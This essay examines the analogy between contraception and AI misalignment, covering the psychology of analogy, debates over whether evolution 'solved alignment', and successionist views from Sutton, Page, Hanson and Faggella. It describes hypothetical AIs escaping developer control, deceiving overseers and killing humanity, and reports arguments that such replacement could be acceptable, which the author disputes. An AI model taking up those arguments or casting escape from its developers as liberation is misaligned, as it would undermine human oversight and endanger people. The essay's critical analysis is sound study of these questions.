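An endnote in the 1989 edition connects the rebellion to contraception. The biologists Steven Rose and Richard Lewontin and the psychologist Leon Kamin had argued that writers like Dawkins treat genes as fixing human behaviour, then bring in free will to avoid the unpleasant consequences. Dawkins replied that genes have only a statistical influence on behaviour and that other influences can override it. He added that people curb their sexual desires when they have to, and that we rebel against our genes "in a small way every time we use contraception". He meant that such rebellion is ordinary and needs no mysterious free will, but the line can also be read as praise. The novelist Arnon Grunberg quotes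 it in a short post, *Rebellion*, and calls it "a beautiful definition of contraception".

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker used himself as an example of rebelling against one's genes. He wrote that he was childless by choice and therefore "a horrible mistake" by Darwinian standards. He added that he was happy that way, and that if his genes didn't like it, they could "go jump in the lake".

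Rose took up that line in a public debate with Pinker, transcribed on the website Edge, and repeated a charge he had earlier made against Dawkins. If genes and development produced the whole mind, Rose asked, where did the part that defies them come from? Pinker answered that no part of the mind is independent of genes and development. One part desires sex and another works out causes and effects. When contraception is available, the reasoning part can see how to get the pleasure without the children. Rose objected that a materialist has to trace the desire to avoid children to the same origins as the desire for sex.

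The two positions were closer than they sounded, because in both, what defies evolution is also a product of evolution, and "rebellion" is a colourful name for old abilities applied to a new invention. Yudkowsky concedes much the same with his "So what?" But readers probably remember the insult to the genes better than the mechanism, which is less vivid.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich took the idea furthest in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He says that people exist because they were good at making copies of genes, though most people think genes exist to make copies of people. Readers "rightly recoil in horror" at this, he writes, and he offers them "an escape hatch": they can study how their own minds work and use that knowledge to set goals that go beyond copying their genes.

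Some philosophers of biology, including David Hull, prefer to call an organism an "interactor" because Dawkins's term "vehicle" makes it sound passive. Stanovich agrees that "interactor" is more accurate, but he openly chooses "vehicle", "survival machine" and "robot" because he wants to disturb readers enough to change how they think. He intends readers to feel horror at being tools of the genes and to want to get away from them.

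Reviewers repeated the message. Prospect used sex with contraception as an example of people pursuing their own pleasure and frustrating the goal that the genes "meant" it to serve. Times Higher Education titled its 2004 review *Break the shackles of genes and memes*. Clark's review, which shares the book's title, *The Robot's Rebellion*, connected Stanovich to Dawkins and to Pinker's remark about the lake, and suggested that human dignity might come from rebelling against the impersonal forces that made us.

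Stanovich's 2004 book *The Robot's Rebellion* describes humans as robots that can rebel against the genes that built them. Readers are glad when the robots rebel, because the robots are people and the genes are mindless. Someone who came across this image in 2004 and hears twenty years later that AI systems may abandon their makers' aims already has an encouraging example of robots doing so.

It is unknown whether anyone draws on this precedent. The books sold well and present the story from the humans' side, but no study seems to have compared people who have read them with people who haven't. Dawkins, Pinker and Stanovich may have sided with the humans for the same reasons any listener does, in which case their books are further examples of the reaction and not its cause. That seems the likelier account for a general audience. The tradition may matter more on AI forums, where many members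 learned about evolution from such books or from Yudkowsky, the analogy's best-known advocate. His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* also taught readers to favor the humans. In it he mentions *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle about aliens who stayed biological too long and slowly became obsessed with outbreeding one another, and he is thankful that this has not happened on Earth.

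### How the feeling carries over without the structure

These causes explain why people approve of the humans. Research on analogy suggests how people might then extend that approval to an AI.

Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call the familiar case in an analogy the base and the unfamiliar one the target. Their example is "An electric circuit is like a plumbing system." Someone who knows that a narrow pipe reduces the flow of water can guess that a resistor reduces the flow of current. This guess is a candidate inference, a claim about the target that completes the pattern it shares with the base. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory holds that people find these patterns by matching relations, such as what causes what, rather than the qualities of the things involved. The wetness of water does not carry over to electricity because the shared pattern does not depend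 on it.

In the contraception analogy, the base is human evolution and the target is AI. The analogy matches the relations between designer, product, training objective and proxy. The candidate inference is that an AI will depart from its training objective, as humans did, to the detriment of its developers. The listener's approval of contraception, like the wetness, is not one of these relations, so people who carried over only the relations would not feel pleased for the AI.

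An experiment by Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus, published in 1993, gives some idea of when people attend to relations. Participants read short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. About a week later, the participants read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Some of the new stories had the same plot as an old one but different characters. In one of these, a country fires badly aimed missiles at a small neighbour and misses, and the neighbour sells it computers. Other new stories had similar characters but a different plot, such as one in which an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers and he kills her with them.

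Similar characters reminded participants of the old stories much more than similar plots did. But when participants compared the stories directly, they judged the ones with similar plots to be the sounder matches. This suggests that the contraception analogy, as a story about humans, sex and freedom, will remind people of other stories with those elements, in which someone throws off a tyrant or a killjoy. It also suggests that people can see past these surface similarities if asked to compare the two cases closely. That would fit the long debates in which Patel and Cannell approved of the humans but did not welcome misaligned AI, since the other speaker kept asking for that comparison.

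The speaker and the listener may also have different purposes in making the comparison. Keith Holyoak defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal" and proposed that the goal guides which parts people match. Gentner (2025) describes his account as an early alternative to hers. The speaker wants to predict what an AI will do, but a listener who wants to know how to feel about it may think the most relevant part of the story is that it ends well for the humans.

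Structure-mapping barely covers feelings. Paul Thagard and Cameron Shelley tried to fill that gap in *Emotional Analogies and Analogical Inference* (2001), which separates three ways emotion enters an analogy. An analogy can be about an emotion, as in "Love is a rose and you better not pick it." It can transfer an emotion from one case to another, as when people understand someone's feelings by imagining how they would react themselves. And it can generate an emotion, as when an unexpected likeness in a joke makes people laugh.

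A speaker who brings up contraception wants listeners' worry about the human case to carry over to AI, but most listeners don't worry about the human case. If any feeling carries over, it is more likely to be satisfaction, because that is what the contraception story tends to arouse. Some tellings also amuse listeners. Yudkowsky's joke about the jar of DNA works because it treats an absurd act as the sensible thing for an aligned human to do, which leads listeners to laugh at evolution's aim rather than grieve for it.

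The transfer also depends on whose feelings the listener can imagine. Barnes and Thagard (1997) argue in *Empathy and Analogy* that empathy is a kind of analogical thinking. To understand how a friend feels about losing a job, someone might recall losing one and project the feeling onto the friend. Most adults can easily do this for a couple who want to have sex without having a baby, but nobody can do it for natural selection, because it has no feelings.

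Research on fiction suggests that the effect is stronger when the reader and the character belong to the same group. A few days before the 2008 US presidential election, Geoff Kaufman and Lisa Libby gave 82 students a short story about a student who puts up with car trouble, rain and long lines to vote. The versions differed in whether the story was told in the first or third person and whether its hero attended the readers' own university or another one. Readers took on the hero's thoughts and feelings most fully when the story was in the first person and the hero attended their university. In that group, 65% later reported voting, compared with 29% of those who read a first-person story about a student from another university.

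The study is small and relies on self-reported votes, and a full short story gives readers far more to identify with than the two-sentence contraception story does. Still, that story meets both conditions, because speakers usually tell it with "we" and every listener belongs to the group.

Suppose a listener has taken the pill for years. She hears that evolution selected people for spreading their genes and that people invented contraception anyway. She is glad they did, and she can't think of anyone it hurt. The speaker then says that an AI may treat its training the same way. She correctly puts the AI in the humans' role, but she was just in that role herself and still sympathizes with whoever holds it, so the AI seems like another underdog getting free. She hasn't yet noticed that she is now in evolution's role and that this time she loses out.

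## Does it follow that a misaligned AI might be fine?

A woman who is glad that humans got free of evolution may feel the same way about an AI that gets free of its developers. Written out as an argument, her reaction looks like this:

1. Humans diverged from evolution's aim.
2. That was good.
3. AI may diverge from our aims.
4. So that may be good too.

Hardly anyone argues in print that a misaligned AI might be fine. A forum post, *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, comes closest. It says the usual contraception story is only half the truth. People could spend all their time on drugs and protected sex, but many go through IVF to have children. They also adopt, buy malaria nets for strangers and would pay to keep Yosemite pretty. "We're the only general intelligence we know of," the post says, "and we turned out alright." It asks how humans ended up "so pleasantly,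 try-not-to-kill-everything misaligned", and whether intelligent beings typically settle into a life of mild leisure.

The author also notices the problem that humans may seem nice simply because a human is judging them. The word "good" appears in lines 2 and 4 with no indication of whose standard applies, and the argument works only if the standard is the same in both. That standard could be the product's, the designer's, or one that favours neither.

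### The product's standard

Evolution produced humans, and by human standards it is good that people can have sex without having a baby. To treat AI the same way, we would have to judge an AI's misalignment by its own standards. The AI would presumably approve, since it would be getting more of what it wants. It follows that a misaligned AI would be fine by its own standards.

That is probably true, but people can't infer from it what will happen to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. It would judge this a success. The agents in Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, who care only about genetic fitness, would be equally satisfied with themselves. Almost any product that gets what it wants will approve of the result, so its approval is no sign that its values are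 good.

"Approve" may even be too strong a word, since the AI might not feel anything. In a parable from Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), an AI burns humans and aliens for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows, because the shows satisfy abstract drives it picked up in training. It has long since had itself taken apart, because that was the efficient way to get more shows. The AI never had feelings, so even before then nobody was there to enjoy the outcome its drives required.

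### The designer's standard

Judged by fitness, contraception was a loss, so line 2 is false and the argument supports the opposite conclusion. Humans diverged, and the result was bad by their designer's measure. An AI's divergence may also be bad by its designer's measure, and this time we are the designer. Read this way, the analogy is the warning the speaker intended.

Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that if an AI's objectives included goodness only the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. A small mismatch may do little harm in training, but the best outcome by one measure is often an extreme case, where measures that agree about ordinary cases tend to diverge. Soares imagines an AI inventing "goodness-condoms" that let it get everything it wants out of the stars without any risk of producing real fun.

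Soares also describes how a repair might look to the one being repaired. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that better does the job the enjoyment evolved to do, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that potential mates will find you dull, the person will make you attractive enough to compensate. Soares would refuse, and so would most readers. To a designer, though, the change is ordinary maintenance. Developers who found that their AI had acquired a useless passion would want to do the same to it, and readers' reactions to the offer give them some idea of how the AI might respond.

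One can fairly object that evolution has no wishes, so nothing went wrong for it. Soares agrees but says this hardly improves the situation, because an AI might likewise conclude that humanity's wishes are too muddled and conflicting to contain anything definite to respect. The objection also makes the AI case look worse, since the people an AI affects have something to lose and evolution did not.

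### Scoring two outcomes

A specific AI case makes the standards easier to compare. Suppose developers train an AI to be helpful, and it comes to want signs of user satisfaction for their own sake. It escapes their control and fills the world's data centres with simple programs that send it messages of thanks in place of its former users, who are dead.

| Standard | Humans with contraception | World run by this AI |
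|---|---|---|
| The product's | Good: people get more of what they want | Good: the AI gets endless thanks |
| The designer's | Bad: fewer genes spread than could have | Bad: the developers lose everything |
| Humans', whichever role they have | Good | Bad |
| An impartial one | Good: people gain and genes can't suffer | Bad if the programs feel nothing, disputed if they are happy |

Contraception and AI misalignment are both acceptable by the product's standard and unacceptable by the designer's. Humans accept the first and reject the second because they are the product of evolution but the designers of AI.

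The listener is wrong to infer from human approval of contraception that humans could approve of what a misaligned AI does. Humans are evolution's product but the AI's designers, so the analogy implies that the AI would judge the outcome good and humans would judge it bad.

### An impartial standard

The listener may answer that she meant simply good, rather than good for humans or for the AI. A world of contented machines could be good even with no humans left. This view deserves to be taken seriously, and some thinkers accept it. But it follows from the contraception story only if we also assume that failed training tends to produce good values. The story offers one case in support of that assumption, and in that case humans are judging the values that the failed training gave them.

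A small calculation shows how much the judge matters. Suppose the listener has no idea what share of such failures turn out well, and treats every share from none to all as equally likely. Her estimate that the next one will turn out well is 1/2. If a reliable judge then examines one failure and finds it good, Laplace's rule of succession gives a new estimate:

(good cases + 1) / (all cases + 2) = (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

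If the judge would have said "good" whatever had happened, the verdict is no evidence and her estimate stays at 1/2. Humans are probably somewhere in between. They condemn a lot of human behaviour, but they judge it by human values.

Even the estimate of 2/3 depends on natural selection and AI training being similar enough to predict one from the other. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives reasons to doubt that they are. Human values came partly from culture, as people formed societies and argued about morals. An AI faces different problems and can solve them in different ways, much as a submarine moves through water without swimming.

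Philosophers have worried about the unreliable judge for other reasons. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give an example inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument replaces the pill with natural selection, which shaped human values by favouring whatever spread genes, not whatever was morally true. Our values would therefore seem right to us whether or not they were, so their seeming right is poor evidence that they are.

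In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) used such an argument against realists, who believe in truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Street prefers the view that moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgments. On that view, if evolution had gone differently, attitudes would have been different, and so would the moral facts.

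Neither view helps the listener much. If realism is true, human approval is weak evidence that evolution's failure produced good values. If Street is right, there is no standard independent of all the judges, and the listener still has to ask whose attitudes count.

Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial, and some critics say that such arguments would undermine too many of our other beliefs as well. The arguments may also help the listener, because if evolution explains away people's belief that humans matter more than other beings, it becomes harder to be sure that a world of AIs would be worse than a human one. But this uncertainty would not give her a reason to expect the AI's world to be good.

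She could also consider the point of view of animals such as pigs, for whom humans probably did not turn out alright. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* observed that humans are consistently nice to one another but not to weaker creatures, and cited how few people are vegan. An AI with the same habits might treat people as most people treat ants.

### Other grounds for hope

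The premise might still be true for reasons unrelated to contraception. *Against Coercion* (2026) raises the possibility that any sufficiently intelligent social being will adopt certain norms, because those norms are stable strategies for cooperation and survival. An AI might then arrive at decent values even if its training failed to instill them.

But an AI may not stay social in the relevant sense. A being that cooperates to survive has a reason to stop once it no longer needs anyone. In another parable from *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, humans travelling in space meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones say they would love to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. The humans ask whether it isn't the nature of sentient life to respect other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing".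 The queen will follow a norm of peaceful trade only as long as the humans remain too powerful to attack.

Commenters on *The curious case* had a similar argument about human kindness. One cited the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who argues that cooperating benefited people because they tended to live near others who behaved as they did and to deal with them repeatedly. The commenter thought that a powerful AI would have little reason to see its behaviour as linked to ours in this way. Another replied that why kindness evolved matters less than the learning process that evolution produced, which fairly reliably makes people kind. Researchers could study that process, just as the Wright brothers studied birds without re-evolving them. This is a sensible proposal for making AI kind on purpose, but it gives no reassurance about an AI whose training has already gone wrong.

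Language models learn from human writing, and this may be a better reason for optimism. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He says they also lack an organism's drive to keep itself alive, because they take their goals from users' prompts. He concludes that the real task is to make sure they apply the ethical values they have learned. If Heylighen is right, AI will probably not diverge far from our aims, so he is disputing line 3 of the argument. He gives no reason to think that an AI that did diverge far would be fine.

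Matthew Barnett, by contrast, defends the impartial conclusion. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of all beings regardless of whose it is. He expects an AI trained largely on human data to have preferences similar to human ones, though not identical. Even an AI with a silly goal might be conscious and enjoy pursuing it. Barnett does not think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much nobler than an AI's desire for a paperclip. By the total utilitarian standard, he finds the value of alignment work very uncertain and plausibly close to zero, although he considers it clearly good for people alive now.

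Barnett quotes an opposing view from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit. Christiano has also considered which unaligned AIs might be good successors to humanity, but *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* reports that he still concludes an aligned AI is preferable.

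Yudkowsky and Soares also claim to judge impartially, and they reach the opposite verdict from Barnett. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their book's supplement, they write that they care about minds of every kind, including minds with values nothing like ours, and that humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they think one built in a hurry might not be conscious, and they doubt that even a conscious one would want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds don't care about variety or about other minds, and that if one of these takes control, it is likely to use up the resources any other civilization would have needed. Wanting strange beings to flourish in their own ways is itself a human value, and an AI won't share it automatically.

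Barnett and the two MIRI researchers disagree about how common consciousness is and about how training on human data affects an AI's preferences. Evidence could shift either side's views on these questions, but the history of birth control doesn't provide any.

### Possible, but how likely?

The listener is at least right that a product can diverge from its training objective and still be good. Evolution selected only for the spread of genes, yet it produced beings who love music and help strangers, which anyone who accepts human values has to call good. The human case is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every misaligned mind must be a disaster.

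Contraception is a single example, so it can't show how likely a good divergence is. Speakers who use it to argue that disaster is likely face the same limitation. A commenter on Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* asked how likely a trained system is to fail catastrophically to achieve X if its learning algorithm rewards X and nobody takes any particular care over alignment. The commenter refused to give a general answer without knowing more about the algorithm, but guessed about 50% for the kind of AI they expected people to build. They did not base the guess on evolution, which they thought too different from AI training to be useful evidence about the number.

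### Did evolution get what it selected for?

Other listeners deny line 1 and say that humans never strayed far from evolution's aim. They are reassured by the designer's success rather than by humans' escape. Evolution made something very intelligent and it worked out well by evolution's own measure, so perhaps developers can expect the same.

Cannell makes the most developed case for this in *Evolution Solved Alignment*. He measures success roughly by how many copies of a species' genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. Complete failure would be extinction, a score of 0. He thinks Soares overlooks this score and focuses on a detail of evolution's design, that people don't consciously pursue fitness.

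Cannell also considers what failure would have looked like. If intelligence regularly made species lose interest in reproducing, some might have left traces of becoming intelligent and then dying out, such as the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early relatives of the elephant. Nobody has found any. He admits that this evidence is not clear-cut, since intelligence may be rare, and humans would not be here to discuss it if their own line had failed. He adds that some people seem to pursue something like fitness deliberately, such as the nobles of earlier centuries who talked of bloodlines. If everyone else stopped having children, genes that encourage this attitude would spread.

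TekhneMakre objected that Cannell was using the wrong measure. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whether or not the species grows. Imagine a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Leave aside the details of inheritance, and say that a fraction *p* of the population carries it. Carriers leave 1 + *s* offspring for each one that a non-carrier leaves, and the harm to the species multiplies everyone's offspring by some number *k* below 1. The carriers' share of the next generation is then:

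*p*(1 + *s*)*k* / [*p*(1 + *s*)*k* + (1 − *p*)*k*] = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *ps*)

The *k* cancels out, so the gene spreads just as fast through a shrinking species as through a growing one, and it can keep spreading until the species is extinct. A gene that helps the species but slightly handicaps its carriers disappears. Selection therefore doesn't select for a large population, even if it sometimes leads to one.

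Cannell replied that a gene which did too much damage would fail in the long run, because selection also acts on larger groups and has produced defences against such genes. He also said that the choice of measure mattered only if humans failed by some reasonable measure. TekhneMakre thought selection acts mostly on genes within a species. If you run a big search, pick out an extreme result and declare that it was the goal all along, misalignment becomes impossible by definition.

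Humans do look like a failure by the relative measure when compared with what they could have achieved. A commenter on *The curious case* noted that selection for the ability to digest milk as an adult, one of the strongest known cases in human history, involved an advantage of about 5%. Frequent sperm donation can give a man an advantage of more than 10,000%, and nearly all men pass it up.

Cannell's low bar for success is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to be reassured about AI. He counts only extinction as an alignment failure and says the same definition applies to AI. An AI that kept a few thousand people in a reserve and used the rest of the planet for itself would not count as a failure under this definition, though its developers would surely consider it one.

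Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this reassurance in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that many people want children, but say the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes opened only recently and will probably widen. Whenever a new technology has offered people more of what they enjoy, such as tastier food or sex without pregnancy, humanity has accepted it. The imagined replacement for DNA would be another such offer. Power does not seem to make people pursue genetic fitness either, since most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. If an AI cares about kindness only as much as people care about fitness, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to invent some equivalent of birth control for kindness and end up pursuing a "pointless shadow" of what humans would want.

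Cannell had already objected to forecasts of this kind in the discussion under his post. He said that people have not replaced their DNA, so the prediction that they will isn't evidence. He added that it would be circular to assume that humans will go extinct and then use this to argue that AI will kill them. Both points are fair, but the population count has a similar weakness. It records what people did with the options they had, not what they would do with options they haven't yet had, and those are the ones that matter for a very capable AI. Cannell grants that evolution's success may not continue indefinitely.

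### The stakes for each designer

Even if Cannell is wrong and contraception is a failure by evolution's measure, it is a mild one. People who use contraception still carry human genes, and many of them have children at some point. Contraception also doesn't stop selection. A commenter on Cannell's post argued that groups with few children will shrink and groups with more will replace them, so people may eventually come to love having children more or sex less. Another commenter agreed that this would happen in a few handfuls of generations, but thought that culture and technology might change too fast for selection to keep up.

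Humans also depend completely on their genes, at least for now. People can use contraception to have fewer children, but a human population can't flourish for long while human genes disappear, because every new person is built from them.

The Victorian writer Samuel Butler thought machines might be kind to people because they would depend on people for their existence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that such dependence can favour behaviour that benefits humans, but only if AI systems continue to need people to restore them after failures and people preferentially restore the ones that behave well. The dependence weakens as AI systems become able to restore themselves, or as they grow too numerous for human help to matter. An AI population that depends entirely on people can't outlast them, but a sufficiently autonomous one can keep expanding while humans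 decline.

Losing control could therefore be far worse for the designer in the AI case than contraception was for evolution. If too many people use the pill, those who don't will have the next generation of children, but if an AI kills everyone, there won't be a next generation. A listener who fully counts the human case as one good result from a reliable judge is still left with a one-in-three chance that the AI's values are bad, and there may be nobody left to correct them.

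## Who accepts that AI with other values could replace us?

Some people have considered a future with no humans left to correct the AI, and they don't mind it. Their view, called successionism, is that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. *Alignment and Succession*, an essay that opposes the idea, credits the name to the AI researcher Andrew Critch and distinguishes two versions. Control successionists think humans should no longer steer the future. Experiential successionists think a world with AIs and no organic life could be as good as ours, or better. Someone who wants incorruptible AI systems to govern a world full of people accepts that humans would lose control, but still wants humanity to survive.

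### The movement in 2026

The best recent account is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), whose reporter attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape US policy on AI. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist hoped that AI would merge with people and then direct its own evolution and theirs, though only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company went further, reasoning that because AIs learned from human writing, the human spirit would live on even if no humans did. He was okay with that "on the cosmic level".

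Not everyone there agreed. Some guests were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to survive. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organized the event, called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

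Vox describes successionism as highly influential and links it to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Their support shows that prominent people like the movement's enthusiasm for technology, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept human extinction. *Alignment and Succession* says successionists are still few, though their influence is growing among the people with the most say over AI, but neither it nor Vox gives a number.

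### Humans as one stage among many

Richard Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, a way of training AI through reward. In remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he asked his audience to suppose that AIs take over and kill everyone. "I mean, is it so bad?" he said. He said that humans had succeeded earlier species, and he found it arrogant to think that our form should last forever.

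Sutton explained himself more fully on Patel's podcast, in the 2025 episode *Richard Sutton*. He thinks succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. Humanity has no unified point of view and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

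The successors might be AIs or AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but pointed out that they allow for very different futures. Sutton had already said that some of these would be bad. His four steps are a forecast and give no reason to welcome the outcome.

Sutton argues from the point of view of the universe that people should be pleased. In his account, dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now creating designed entities. Humans, like other animals and plants, are replicators and can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas the makers of a designed mind would understand it and could change it deliberately. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this stage, and in the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense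 of adventure".

In this argument, Sutton describes evolution as history and as a process that design is about to replace. He doesn't claim that natural selection justifies AI. But today's AI fits his description of design badly, because developers don't understand the systems they train the way an engineer understands a bridge. Sutton may be right about later systems, but the contraception analogy is a warning about systems whose goals are unknown to their makers.

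Sutton is also open to change because he thinks humanity's record is poor. He pointed out that most people have never controlled atom bombs or nation states, and his episode of Faggella's podcast is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. That is a fair point, but people with no say over atom bombs can still care whether anyone drops one. Patel replied that he would want to know what kind of change was coming. A Russian who was tired of the tsar, for example, would have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolshevik Revolution would bring. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but said they should recognize the limits of their control and not feel entitled to have things their way because they were here first.

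Later in the conversation, Sutton said it was very important that change be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his question about AIs killing everyone, since people would not have agreed to be killed. If he means that change is acceptable only when it is voluntary, he rejects most of the outcomes that the contraception analogy warns about.

Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly made a related argument to Elon Musk in a conversation that Vox dates to 2015. According to a New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page said humans would merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

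The account is second-hand and very short, but it contains two separate arguments. Page's forecast borrows from natural selection the idea that competition produces a winner. His accusation is the moral claim that a mind's species shouldn't affect how much it matters, which people could accept even if they had never heard of evolution. The word "best" blurs the two arguments, because competition favours whatever helps a competitor win, which may not be good for anyone. For example, a gene can spread through a species even as it reduces its population.

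### AI as offspring

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, appeals to evolution most directly. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of people code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that developers are giving AIs our tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and that AIs will pass these on to the AIs they build. He therefore thinks that anyone whose instinct is to fight AIs is making "a huge evolutionary mistake", because natural selection favours instincts that favour descendants, even very different ones.

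Hanson compares the fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should leave Earth, in case people in space one day outnumber those at home and kill them. He says it might make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but until then the people who might live in space are just some of our possible descendants.

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) disputes that AIs are descendants in the evolutionary sense. They clearly aren't by the measure of inclusive genetic fitness, because an AI inherits no DNA. Even a galaxy of AIs who loved human jokes and kept human laws would add nothing to our genetic fitness. Hanson's argument depends on his broader definition of genes. Cannell relied on a similar definition when he said that ideas and technology would keep evolving after people had left biology behind.

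Even if the broader definition is right, it isn't obvious why anyone should care what natural selection favours. A listener who approves of contraception has already decided not to care. Hanson wants people to act in the ways selection favours, while this listener is glad that they don't. They could reach the same verdict on AI, but for nearly opposite reasons, and she would have to give up hers to adopt his.

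Hanson also argues that values will change with or without AI. In an exchange that appears in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the researcher Katja Grace said it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks is good. Hanson replied that human values, including those on gender, family, work and religion, had already changed a great deal and would keep changing. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes people's particular fear of AIs partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

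The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers these arguments in a series of essays on otherness and control. He thinks Hanson says too little to show that AIs will be like us. Developers can train an AI to fit into the human economy without giving it human values, and the laws that now protect people may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. A commenter defended Hanson by arguing that AIs may not form a united front. Clever people could band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group.

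Carlsmith takes changing values more seriously. He says that if Hanson is right, and our descendants will eventually care about nothing we value even if no one builds AI, then people who want the future to be good have a reason to influence future humans too. The chance that human values will change this much is no reason to worry less about AI with other values.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't keep later generations like themselves. Carlsmith answers that we are, but that nearly everyone is glad that the process that created them didn't aim at someone with different values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad of that. Carlsmith prefers to ask what the Greeks would think if they understood everything that has happened since. If someone could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, its abolition was an improvement by Aristotle's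 own standards. Hanson can't easily defend past changes in values this way, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with them.

Carlsmith's test also shows a difference between the two halves of the contraception analogy. AI developers, and everyone else an AI would affect, can consider a future and say whether they would endorse it, while natural selection can't understand or endorse the pill.

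Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's unease about control. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, since she never existed. He thinks AI training is less innocent because it doesn't look like making a new mind from scratch. But he doesn't think all fear of others is bigotry. If Bob likes murder and is about to get a lot of power, you can reasonably fear for your children, whatever else you believe about tolerance.

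### A successor worth having

Faggella wants AI to take over only if it is a "worthy successor", which he argues AI developers should aim to build. An article on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society gives his definition, an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. In New York he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He said the flame may be the most precious thing in the universe, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further and have blissful experiences beyond human imagination.

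This argument uses evolution only to suggest that humans need not be the last in the line. It depends mainly on the AI being conscious and having good experiences. An AI that has merely stopped wanting what its developers wanted may meet neither condition.

Faggella uses the word "potentia" for what a successor should have more of. *Alignment and Succession* questions whether any single word can cover everything valuable. People who say they value complexity, for example, might be dismayed to learn that on one mathematical definition the most complex thing possible is random noise. Soares's parable of the AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows makes the same point. The shows are extremely complex, and no two of the puppets' utterances are alike, so they should satisfy an engineer who had said he valued complexity. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession* reads Faggella more generously,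 as asking what kind of process should guide the future without presupposing that AIs must take our place.

The essay also imagines a "forest successionist" who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that have more of whatever people enjoy about real ones. Another commenter replied that forests obviously can be improved. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast, and an engineered forest could have enormous trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The commenter would be elated if such a forest existed somewhere, but would not replace every forest on Earth with it. In this analogy, replacing every forest corresponds to what successionists who accept human extinction are proposing.

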